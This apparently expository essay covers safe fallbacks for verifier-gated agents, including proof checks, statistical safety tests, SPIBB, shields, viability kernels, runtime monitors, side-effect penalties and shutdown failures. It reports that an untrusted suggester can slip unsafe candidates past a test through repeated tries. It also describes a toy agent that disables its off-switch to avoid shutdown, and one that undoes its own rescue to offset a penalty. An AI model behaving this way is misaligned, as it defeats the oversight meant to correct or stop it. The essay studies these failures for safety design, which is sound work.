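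Schmidhuber's theorem is correct, but it covers only the rewrites that the machine makes and does not show that it will ever make one. His relaxed version, with ≥ in place of >, helps when an action provably achieves the maximum utility, since waiting cannot beat that, but few actions do. A designer therefore has to choose between two kinds of fallback. If the fallback is a simple, fixed plan, the target theorems are feasible to prove, but the agent may settle too early. If the fallback is to continue searching, the agent avoids that problem but may never do anything except search. For an agent whose main purpose is to be safe, the fixed plan seems clearly better, because the agent's suggester can at least propose saving the 1,000 people without giving up the search.

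### Repeated decisions

Fallenstein and Soares's model contains one observation and one action, and EU covers everything that happens afterwards. A real agent makes many decisions, so the definition of EU has to specify what the agent does after action a. If it specifies that the agent goes on using its suggester and verifier, every target theorem becomes a claim about future proofs, and Schmidhuber's difficulty returns. The alternative is to compare "take a once, then follow πfb for ever" with "follow πfb for ever". The agent won't actually follow πfb for ever, but the policy improvement theorem, a standard result about sequential decisions, shows that if each action it takes passes this comparison, it will do at least as well as if it had.

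The theorem concerns an agent that moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. V(s) is the expected discounted total from state s if the agent always follows πfb, and Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total if it takes action a once and then follows πfb. *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021), a set of notes on the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), gives the theorem for deterministic policies: if Q(s, π′(s)) ≥ V(s) in every state s, then always following π′ is at least as good as always following πfb, from every starting state. If also Q(s, π′(s)) > V(s) in some state s, then π′ is strictly better than πfb from that state.

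Take π′ to be the gated agent, which accepts an action a in state s only with a proof that Q(s, a) ≥ V(s). Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the rewards it collects, S₁, S₂ and so on for the states it reaches, and E for the expected value. The proof then goes as follows:

1. In every state, V(s) ≤ Q(s, π′(s)). Either the verifier accepted a proof of this, or the agent used the fallback and the two sides are equal.
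2. By the definition of Q, the right-hand side is E[R₁ + γV(S₁)], the first reward plus the discounted value of following πfb from the next state.
3. Line 1 also holds in state S₁, so V(S₁) is at most the expected value of R₂ + γV(S₂). Substituting this gives V(s) ≤ E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²V(S₂)].
4. After n such substitutions, V(s) is at most the expected discounted reward that the gated agent collects in n steps, plus the expected value of γⁿV(Sₙ).
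5. If rewards are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. What remains is the expected total of the gated agent.

Suppose a fallback earns 1 per step and γ is 0.9. Its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. A proposal that earns 1.5 now and leaves the equipment as it was is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5, so it passes. An agent that finds such a proposal at every step earns a discounted total of 15. Another proposal earns 3 now but damages the equipment, so that the fallback is worth only 7 from then on. This proposal is worth 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.3, so the verifier rejects it, although a rule that compared only immediate rewards would have accepted it.

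Each of these proofs concerns the world, one action and πfb, a fixed program that the designers know in advance, and none mentions the agent's own later proofs. If the suggester finds something better at a later step, the result can only rise above the value in the earlier proof. The designers still have to believe that the theory is sound, since line 1 relies on it, but the agent never has to prove this.

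The theorem requires the state to include all the relevant information the suggester has about what will happen next. Otherwise the suggester can select its offers as it did with the coin that had already landed. The fallback must also remain available after the action, which is doubtful if the action rewrites the agent's software. Comparing one action at a time also excludes plans that beat the fallback only if the agent departs from it for several steps in a row. Suppose opening a door gives a reward of −1, and behind it is a reward of 10 that πfb would never collect. Opening the door and then following πfb is worth less than following πfb from the start, so the verifier rejects the first step. The suggester can avoid this by proposing the whole plan as one action, if the agent's set of actions allows it.

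The theorem doesn't answer the asteroid objection either, because a guarantee of doing no worse than πfb is weak if πfb saves nobody. In ordinary policy iteration, a planner replaces the old policy with the improved one, computes the new policy's values and repeats the comparison, so the standard rises each time. A verifier-gated agent could raise its standard in the same way, but only by replacing πfb with a new fixed program that it can evaluate. If it used its own gated behaviour as the fallback, the comparison would again depend on its future proofs.

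### Tests on data instead of proofs

Someone improving a medical treatment usually has records of past patients rather than axioms about the body. A statistical test on those records can replace the proof, with a small chance of error. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed learning algorithms that use such tests. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution, taken over the random draw of its data, must be at most δ.

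Their algorithm divides the data into two parts, in one version 20% and 80%. It uses the first part to choose a single candidate that looks likely to perform well and pass the test, and the second to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The selection step corresponds to the suggester and the test to the verifier. Because the selection step doesn't use the test data, the test limits the probability of wrongly accepting a candidate, however bad the candidate is.

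Proving that a candidate is at least as good as the fallback can take a lot of data. Suppose each day of treatment gets a score between 0 and 1, the current treatment is known to average 0.50, and a candidate averages 0.60 in the test data. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, requires a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2m) for m independent days. With δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.12 for 100 days and 0.04 for 1,000. The candidate leads by 0.10, so the same treatment fails with 100 days of data and passes with 1,000. Thomas and colleagues also offer versions based on Student's t-test, which need less data but rely on assumptions that may be only approximately true.

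One of their experiments used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to adjust insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. Their algorithm changed the initial policy only when a test gave high confidence that dangerously low blood sugar would not become more common. Over 200 trials, it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and one to five months of simulated data were enough for some safe improvements. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made it more common, even though its objective also penalised low blood sugar. Because the test only compares a new policy with the initial one, if a doctor's initial policy causes frequent low blood sugar, the new one may cause just as much.

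Another experiment used a fixed standard instead of a baseline. The researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams and required the average errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, whereas the new algorithms stayed within the limit with a probability of about 95%.

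When the result is "No Solution Found", Thomas and colleagues recommend returning to the existing solution if there is one. They acknowledge that their approach may not be viable for some applications that need a decision. The diabetes patient can keep the old dosing rule, but a university that has never predicted grades has no existing method to return to.

Unlike a formal proof check, a statistical test can also pass a bad candidate by luck, and repeated attempts make this more likely. Thomas and colleagues warn that if an algorithm picks freely among many solutions that each look safe on the same data, the chance that its choice is unsafe can be as large as δ times the number of solutions. With δ = 0.05, this limit reaches 100% at twenty solutions. An untrusted suggester that could keep submitting candidates would eventually get a bad one through, so designers have to limit the number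 of attempts or divide δ among them, and keep the test data secret.

### Falling back one action at a time

Rejecting a whole policy is wasteful if only a few actions or states have too little data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies the fallback separately to each action in each state. The method, SPIBB, starts from a fixed set of records and the baseline policy that produced them. It counts how often each action occurs in each state. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy takes the action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action looks best in a model estimated from the data.

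"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy scores no more than a slack ζ below the baseline. The slack shrinks only slowly as the threshold N grows. The paper's first test used a 5 × 5 grid with four actions and γ = 0.95. At N = 20, one of the thresholds tested, and δ = 0.05, the main term of the formula for ζ is about 128. No policy on this grid can score above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. Without any copying, an earlier theorem would need about 8 million records of every action in every state to reduce the slack to 0.1. The case for SPIBB at practical thresholds is therefore experimental.

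Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in a grid where each move went in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They ran the experiment 100,000 times, training on a new dataset each time, and measured both the average score and the average of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, because an action that had succeeded once or twice by luck looked excellent in the estimated model. A more cautious method, which planned for the worst model compatible with the data, produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except that it fell slightly below with low thresholds and only ten recorded trajectories.

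A second experiment varied the quality of the baseline in randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the baseline was a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, ordinary learning was safe and did better than SPIBB on small datasets, since almost anything beats such a baseline. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Falling back is therefore most valuable when the fallback is already hard to beat. In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, ordinary learning produced a policy much worse than the baseline, while a version of SPIBB improved on it.

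Later work relaxed several of the method's conditions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no threshold with a limit on how far the policy may move, which tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves a guarantee for cases where the baseline is unknown and must be estimated from records, such as those of decisions made by human staff. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes a binary search that finds the threshold for a chosen ζ and δ. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) covers agents that keep learning while they act. Its baseline is the current policy, and it proves that this policy improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the last. The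 algorithm matched or exceeded strong competitors on a benchmark of Atari games.

### Requiring safety as well

All these guarantees are relative to the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB assumes its baseline is safe, and they add a separate safety requirement. The user lists the unsafe states and the target states, and specifies which transitions are possible. The algorithm uses the data to compute a range for the probability of each transition, wide enough that all the true values lie inside with high confidence. It then assumes the worst values in those ranges and removes every action that would make the agent's probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state too low. The remaining actions form the "shield".

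The shield applies to the baseline as well as to the new policy. Any probability the baseline gives to forbidden actions is divided equally among the permitted ones. This is essential because SPIBB copies the baseline wherever data are scarce and would otherwise copy its unsafe actions too.

The safety guarantee does not keep the total risk of repeated decisions within the limit, because the algorithm judges each action on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on, and it ignores risks already taken. Suppose the limit on risk is 20%, and some action has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, with a perfectly safe exit still available. The shield permits the action every time, and an agent that takes it ten times survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. By contrast, if each action is at least as good as following the fallback,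 the policy improvement theorem shows that the resulting policy is too.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield in 1,000 trials on each of four benchmarks. The shielded methods did better both on average and in the worst ten trials, especially with little data. On the largest benchmark, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst trials with a shield were better than the average trial without one at every dataset size. On an icy grid with holes, shielded agents with very little data never reached the goal, but they almost never fell into a hole. Results were weaker in randomly generated problems, where many actions carry some risk of eventually leading to a trap. The guarantee assumes that every state has at least one action within the limit. If a state has none, the algorithm permits the action that comes closest and others nearly as good, and the guarantee no longer applies.

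## When is doing nothing safe?

A 100-litre tank fills at 5 litres a minute. Its drain removes 8 litres a minute but takes 2 minutes to open, during which nothing flows out. A verifier-gated agent operates the drain valve. When no proposal passes the check, the agent falls back to the null action: it sends no command, and the valve stays as it is.

If the valve is closed, this fallback floods the room from any starting level. A tank holding 60 litres overflows in 8 minutes, and an empty one overflows in 20. The agent could prevent this by opening the drain while the tank holds 90 litres or less, because the water rises by 10 litres while the valve opens and then falls by 3 litres a minute. At 91 litres, no command can prevent a flood, even though the tank has not yet overflowed.

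Searching for a proof uses up some of this margin. If the suggester takes a minute to prove that opening the drain is a good idea, the water rises 5 litres in the meantime, and the limit drops from 90 litres to 85. A search of m minutes lowers it to 90 − 5m litres. An agent that starts at 60 litres can search for 6 minutes, and if it has no proof by then, it can no longer keep the tank from overflowing.

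Now suppose the drain is already open. The null action leaves it open, so the tank empties and the agent can search indefinitely. The command is the same in both cases, and the water level may be too. Only the valve position differs, so designers who left it out of the state description could not tell whether doing nothing was safe.

### Three sets of states

Let K be the set of acceptable states, which for the tank means every state with at most 100 litres. Designers need to distinguish three sets within K:

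- A state is safe under no input if the system stays in K for ever when the agent takes only the null action.
- A state is viable if some sequence of commands keeps the system in K for ever.
- Harm is unavoidable from a state if every sequence of commands eventually takes the system out of K.

Every state that is safe under no input is also viable, but many viable states are not safe under no input. For the tank, the sets look like this:

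| Valve | Safe under no input | Viable | Harm unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No level | Up to 90 litres | Above 90 litres |
| Opening, 1 minute left | Up to 95 litres | Up to 95 litres | Above 95 litres |
| Open | Up to 100 litres | Up to 100 litres | No level |

The set of viable states comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, calls it the viability kernel of K. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, write it compactly as

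Viab(K) = {x ∈ K | ∃u, ∀t ≥ 0, φ(t, x, u) ∈ K},

where φ(t, x, u) is the state that the system reaches at time t if it starts at x and receives the commands u. In words, there is a way of steering that works at all times. If x is in K but not in the kernel, then for every u there is some time t at which the system is outside K. Roboticists know such states from Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states*, which defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a wall.

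Aubin also defines an invariance kernel, the set of states from which every possible future stays in K. This is the right notion for the null action when the surroundings are unpredictable, because once the agent's input is fixed at "no command", futures can differ only through outside disturbances. Doing nothing is safe if none of these disturbances leads out of K. Suppose the inflow can vary between 4 and 6 litres a minute. With the drain open, the null action is still safe, because 6 is less than 8. With the valve closed, the agent must now start opening it by the time the volume reaches 88 litres instead of 90, to allow for 12 litres of inflow while it opens. If the inflow could reach 9 litres a minute and stay there, the null action would be unsafe even with the drain open.

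### Proving safety for ever

A system that moves in discrete steps stays in a set S for ever if it starts there and every possible next state from S is also in S. A designer who wants to rely on the null action can therefore look for a set S inside K that passes this one-step check when the agent sends no command. For the tank, S can be all states with the drain open and at most 100 litres, since a minute later the drain is still open and the level is no higher.

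A small set with an easy proof is enough, even if it leaves out some safe states, as long as the designer can also show that the system is in the set whenever the agent falls back.

Finding the whole viability kernel is much harder. Aubin describes an algorithm that computes it on a grid of states, but the tables become very large with more than four or five state variables. Simulation needs less memory, but it covers only a finite number of steps, so it cannot show that the system will stay within its limits forever. In robotics, LaValle considers the region of inevitable collision too complicated to compute in general. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adapts the grid algorithm to moving robots and obtains permanent safety in two special cases, but says this is not possible in general.

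Safety can also depend on whether the model treats time as continuous or discrete. Aubin's example is the logistic equation, a model of growth. In continuous time, x′ = rx(1 − x) keeps x between 0 and 1 if it starts there. The discrete version, xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ), can take x outside that range. With r = 5 and x = 0.5, for example, the next value is 1.25. A valid proof about one model therefore doesn't establish safety for a system that behaves like the other.

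Sometimes the agent needs the null action to be harmless only for a moment. For each viable state, Aubin defines a regulation map, the set of commands that lead to another viable state. In a discrete-time system, an agent that always chooses from this set stays in K for ever. If the tank's controller acts once a minute and the valve is closed, the null action is in the set up to 85 litres, and above that only "open" is. Waiting is then acceptable as a temporary fallback, provided that something else opens the valve in time. (The simple controllers that engineers verify in advance do this job.)

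### Looking far enough ahead

Designers who cannot prove that a system will stay safe indefinitely may check that nothing bad happens in the next few seconds. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) explains why this can fail, using the example of a robot that moves along a line. If the robot's speed is v and its maximum acceleration or braking is a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a = 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres.

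This is enough for a fixed obstacle. If the obstacle is approaching at speed w, the robot has to stop and then reverse until it matches that speed, so it needs a gap of (v + w)²/2a. With w = 5 metres per second, the required gap grows from 10 metres to 22.5. The obstacle will eventually hit a robot that stays at rest, from any starting distance, so the robot must start reversing while the obstacle is at least 2.5 metres away.

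Suppose the obstacle is 100 metres away and the robot is at rest. The collision is 20 seconds away, so a check that covers only the next 10 seconds approves the null action. A 30-second check would detect this collision, but it could miss one with an obstacle that starts further away or moves more slowly. Fraichard therefore argues that a robot should in general reason over an infinite horizon. He allows exceptions, such as a static environment, where the robot only needs to look ahead for as long as it takes to stop.

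Experience can also be misleading. Fraichard reviewed several robots that had guided visitors through museums or carried passengers through crowds. They had run for long periods without noticeable collision problems, although none of their collision avoidance methods could guarantee safety among moving objects. He conjectures that people avoided the robots. If so, a robot's inaction was harmless because the people around it moved out of the way, and its safety record would not apply where nobody does.

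### What halting a program can enforce

In computer security, the counterpart of doing nothing is halting a program. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that track a program's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule. One of his rules is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts the program before it can send a message.

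Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Whether a run of the program breaks the rule must depend only on that run. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair it. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Such rules, called safety properties, require that some bad thing never happens.

Many useful rules require a good thing to happen rather than forbid a bad one. "Every user eventually gets access" is not a safety property, because however long a user has waited, access may still come, so there is never a point when the monitor should step in. Similarly, if a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver it, but the program can comply by stopping, and the customer gets nothing.

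Even some safety properties are unenforceable. One example is the rule that no user may wait longer than a certain number of seconds. It is a safety property because a violation is visible after a finite time and can't be undone. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by halting the program, because the user's wait continues. Counting the program's execution steps instead of seconds wouldn't help the user, but Schneider points out that it makes the rule enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps.

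Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into an exact criterion. They divide events into controllable ones, such as logins, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, such as clock ticks, which it can see but not prevent. They also consider a monitor that permits or denies each controllable action and lets the program try another after a denial, as a verifier does with a suggester.

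Two of their examples show the difference. One rule forbids logins for 3 time units after a failed attempt. A monitor can enforce it by counting ticks and blocking logins until three have passed. The other rule requires the system to deliver whatever a user requests within 3 time units. After a request and three ticks without delivery, the rule has not yet been broken, so the monitor has no reason to intervene. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent it because monitors can't block ticks.

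The criterion is as follows. Assume that a program can decide which finite sequences of events are possible. Halting can then enforce a rule if and only if:

1. every run that breaks the rule contains a point, not immediately after an only-observable event, from which no continuation obeys the rule;
2. a program can decide whether a finite sequence of events is the beginning of some run that obeys the rule;
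3. the rule holds before anything has happened.

Condition 1 is the important one for a fallback. It means that the monitor must be able to block any step that makes a violation inevitable.

The rule "the tank never overflows" fails this condition. If the valve starts closed, a run of only clock ticks ends in a flood, and the monitor has no command to block. The rule fails even if the valve starts open. Suppose the program closes it at 40 litres. A monitor that must allow every harmless run has to permit this, because the program could still reopen the valve in time. If the program then does nothing, the tank overflows on a clock tick.

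If the valve starts open, the stricter rule "never close the valve" solves the problem, because it is enforceable and implies that the tank never overflows. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one as well, but also forbids some harmless runs. If the valve starts closed, blocking commands does not help, and the tank needs a fallback that sends the command "open".

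Designers can often find out in advance whether a rule is enforceable. Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide this when a finite-state automaton (a diagram with finitely many states and labelled transitions) describes the rule. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the computation may be very long in the worst case. If the automaton is deterministic, however, an unenforceable rule is easy to recognise, because an event that can be observed but not prevented leads directly from some permitted state to a violation. If the automaton can also store information on a stack, no algorithm can decide the question in every case.

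### Nothing compared with what?

So far, we have used the set K to define which outcomes are acceptable. Designers often cannot write down such a set for a complicated environment, so some have instead tried to limit how much an agent changes its environment. They reward the agent for its task and subtract a penalty for side effects. To calculate the penalty, they compare the actual state of the world with a baseline. The obvious baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, but "doing nothing" can mean more than one thing.

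*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines in small grid worlds. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty measures how far the world has moved from its state when the agent began. In one world, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, and the penalty counts the customer's changes as well as the agent's, so the agent knocks the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

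The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with what it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the baseline causes a different problem in a test world where a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, but because the vase breaks in the baseline, it counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

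The stepwise-inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent gets one penalty for rescuing the vase, at the same step as the reward. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

The experiments largely confirmed these predictions. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, the starting-state baseline scored 0 in the sushi world with both of the more refined measures of change. Most versions of the inaction baseline scored 0 in the vase world. The stepwise baseline did well in both worlds. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reports the same pattern in five small worlds. The starting-state version of its agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person, the inaction version put the rescued vase back, and the stepwise version passed all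 five tests.

Their penalty measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most reward of type i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty for a is then

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, null)|.

If a is the null action, every term is zero. Doing nothing therefore never incurs a penalty, whatever its consequences.

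This convention specifies what to measure and is not evidence of safety. In the tank with a closed valve, the agent receives no penalty for waiting until the flood, but opening the drain counts as a disturbance. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that one is hard to define without reference to the task.

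*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' penalty by adjusting its weight while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This leaves less guesswork about how heavy the penalty should be, but the designer still has to specify a baseline action.

### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still whole, so comparing the result with doing nothing shows little damage. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes it being on the belt, so the breakage counts as something that would have happened anyway.

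Looking at future rewards does not automatically solve this. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is running. They calculate that disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and doing nothing now is worth γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.996, the value they used in their experiments, these come to 250 and 249. The penalty for disabling the off-switch is therefore only 1, even though the agent would have lost all 250 if it had been shut down.

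The figures are so close because "doing nothing" lasts for just one step. The calculation assumes that the agent then pursues the auxiliary reward as well as it can, which means disabling the switch on the next step. (In the same way, waiting a minute at 60 litres looks almost as good as opening the drain, if one assumes that the agent will open it a minute later.)

Turner and colleagues' remedy is to compare two simulations, called rollouts. In one, the agent takes the proposed action and then does nothing for several steps. In the other, it does nothing from the start. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running at the end of the first simulation but has shut down by the end of the second, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large. Their full agent, which used rollouts, left the switch alone, while a version without them disabled it. However, a version that used rollouts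 but penalised only losses of ability also disabled the switch, because avoiding shutdown is not a loss.

A rollout of fixed length misses whatever happens after it ends. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the two simulations at every later step, weighting the comparison k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. The steps from n onwards have a combined weight of γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, permanent damage that begins after 100 steps gets 37% of the weight it would get if it began immediately, and permanent damage that begins after 500 steps gets less than 1%. Both methods also need a good model of what happens when the agent does nothing, and the experiments supplied a perfect one.

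### Small changes that add up

Redefining the default at every step also lets small permitted changes add up to a large one. Suppose a tank's inflow and outflow are equal, so the null action keeps the level where it is. The tank contains 50 litres and can hold 100, and the verifier accepts any action that leaves at most 2 litres more than the null action would. The agent adds 2 litres. On the next cycle, doing nothing would leave 52 litres, so the agent may raise the level to 54. If it keeps adding 2 litres, the tank is full after 25 actions and overflows on the next, although every action was within the limit.

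How quickly such changes add up depends on what the system does with a disturbance when left alone. Let dₙ be the difference after n steps between the actual state and the state if the agent had never acted. Let ε be the largest departure allowed at each step, and suppose that one step of the null action multiplies an existing difference by at most c. Then

dₙ₊₁ ≤ c·dₙ + ε.

If c is 1, as in the balanced tank, the difference can reach nε, which is 50 litres after 25 steps with ε = 2. If c is less than 1, disturbances fade and the difference never exceeds ε/(1 − c). With c = 0.5 and the same ε, that is 4 litres however long the agent runs. If c is greater than 1, disturbances grow and the bound becomes ε(cⁿ − 1)/(c − 1). With c = 1.1 and the same ε, that is about 197 after 25 steps. A limit per step can therefore be adequate for a room that returns to its usual temperature but useless for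 a spreading infection.

A penalty works a little better than a limit here because it applies to each of the 25 additions. But it doesn't cap the total, so the agent will keep adding water if the reward for each 2 litres exceeds the penalty.

The meliorizing criterion does not have this weakness as long as it allows no slack. If each action is at least as good as following the fallback from the current state, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the whole sequence is too. But if the verifier accepts actions that are worse than the fallback by up to ε, the losses can add up to ε/(1 − γ) in discounted value. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per step allows a total loss of up to 1.

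Going back to a single fixed baseline would stop the drift but bring back offsetting. Designers can instead keep the stepwise comparison and give the agent a budget for total changes, say 10 litres of water added or removed. Removing water it has just added uses up more of the budget, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its own work. The budget must cover the whole run, since resetting it every morning would allow another 10 litres each day.

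A more direct way to ensure safety is to require a proof that each action keeps the system in a set S, inside K, that the system never leaves when it receives no input. If the system starts in S, neither an accepted action nor the null action can take it out, however many cycles pass. In the balanced tank, S contains every level up to 100 litres, so the verifier rejects the addition that would cause the overflow. This requirement would still let the agent fill the tank from 50 litres to 100 in a single action, so designers who also want to limit side effects need the budget as well.

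## Is shutting down a safe fallback?

Once an agent has shut down, its surroundings have to stay acceptable until somebody restarts it or takes over. Whether they do depends on what "shutdown" means. Engineers use the word for three different things:

- stopping the computation, so that the processor produces no more output;
- stopping the machine's effects, such as movement, heat or payments;
- bringing the machine to a state that it can hold, such as parked at the roadside.

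Shutting down can conflict with reaching a safe state. If an airborne drone's flight computer halts, nothing steers the drone, and if its motors stop, it falls. Landing would put the drone in a state where it can safely stay, but the computer and motors have to keep working for another minute to get it there.

### A computation that something still needs

Stopping the computation is safe if nothing still needs its output, or if a backup without the same fault takes over in time. The Ariane 5 rocket met neither condition on its first flight, on 4 June 1996.

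The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement for the main computer. One was active and the other was on standby, with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both units kept running their pre-launch alignment routine for about 40 seconds of the flight, although it served no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed the routine to continue for a while in case of a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. After about 37 seconds, the routine tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767.

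The specification required the unit to report any exception of this kind, save a record and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered so sharply that it broke up.

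The Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Restarting was not feasible, because a unit cannot easily work out its orientation again in mid-flight. But both units were healthy and could have kept sending their best estimates, so ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* says that designers should not allow any sensor to stop sending best-effort data.

Shutdown was a sensible response to random hardware failures, which were the faults the designers had in mind. If such a failure stops a unit on one flight in 1,000, two independent units both fail on one flight in a million. But if a design error stops a unit on one flight in 1,000, both units stop on that flight because they run the same program on nearly the same data. Similarly, a spare copy of a verifier helps if a chip breaks, but not if the code has a bug.

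### Heat after shutdown

Stopping a machine's effects is safe only if the process doesn't continue by itself. In a nuclear reactor, control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel continues to produce heat as the products of fission decay. The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner found a simple approximation for this heat in the 1940s:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t⁻⁰·² − (t + T)⁻⁰·²]

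Here P₀ is the reactor's heat output before shutdown, P is the output t seconds after shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. For a reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 180 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 13 MW |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 7 MW |

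A reactor that has been shut down for a day can still produce 13 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about 6 kilograms of water every second, so its cooling system has to keep running.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, three reactors were running when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. All three shut down automatically, as designed. But the earthquake also cut off the plant's outside power, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. The operators could no longer cool the fuel, and all three cores melted. Shutting down the reactors was safe only while the plant had power to cool them.

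### Spacecraft that must not stop

Most spacecraft have a safe mode designed to bring them to a state they can maintain. After a fault, the spacecraft stops its scientific work, points its solar panels at the Sun or its antenna at Earth, and waits for instructions. This is a good fallback on a long journey through empty space, where a few days' delay rarely matters.

NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, because its main computer was overloaded. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, and engineers needed until 7 July to restore normal operations. The probe was covering more than a million kilometres a day, so with a three-day pause during the flyby it would have missed the observations it had travelled nine years to make. For the days around the flyby, engineers therefore replaced safe mode with an "encounter mode",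 in which the computer would respond to a fault by resetting itself and resuming the plan.

The Cassini probe had a similar arrangement in 2004, when it had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn. If the engine failed, the software would switch to a spare and continue, because Cassini would fly past the planet if it stopped braking. Continuing after a fault is risky, but in both cases stopping would almost certainly have defeated the mission's purpose.

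### A car that moved after it had stopped

Makers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term only means a stable stopped condition, in which the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked too late and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

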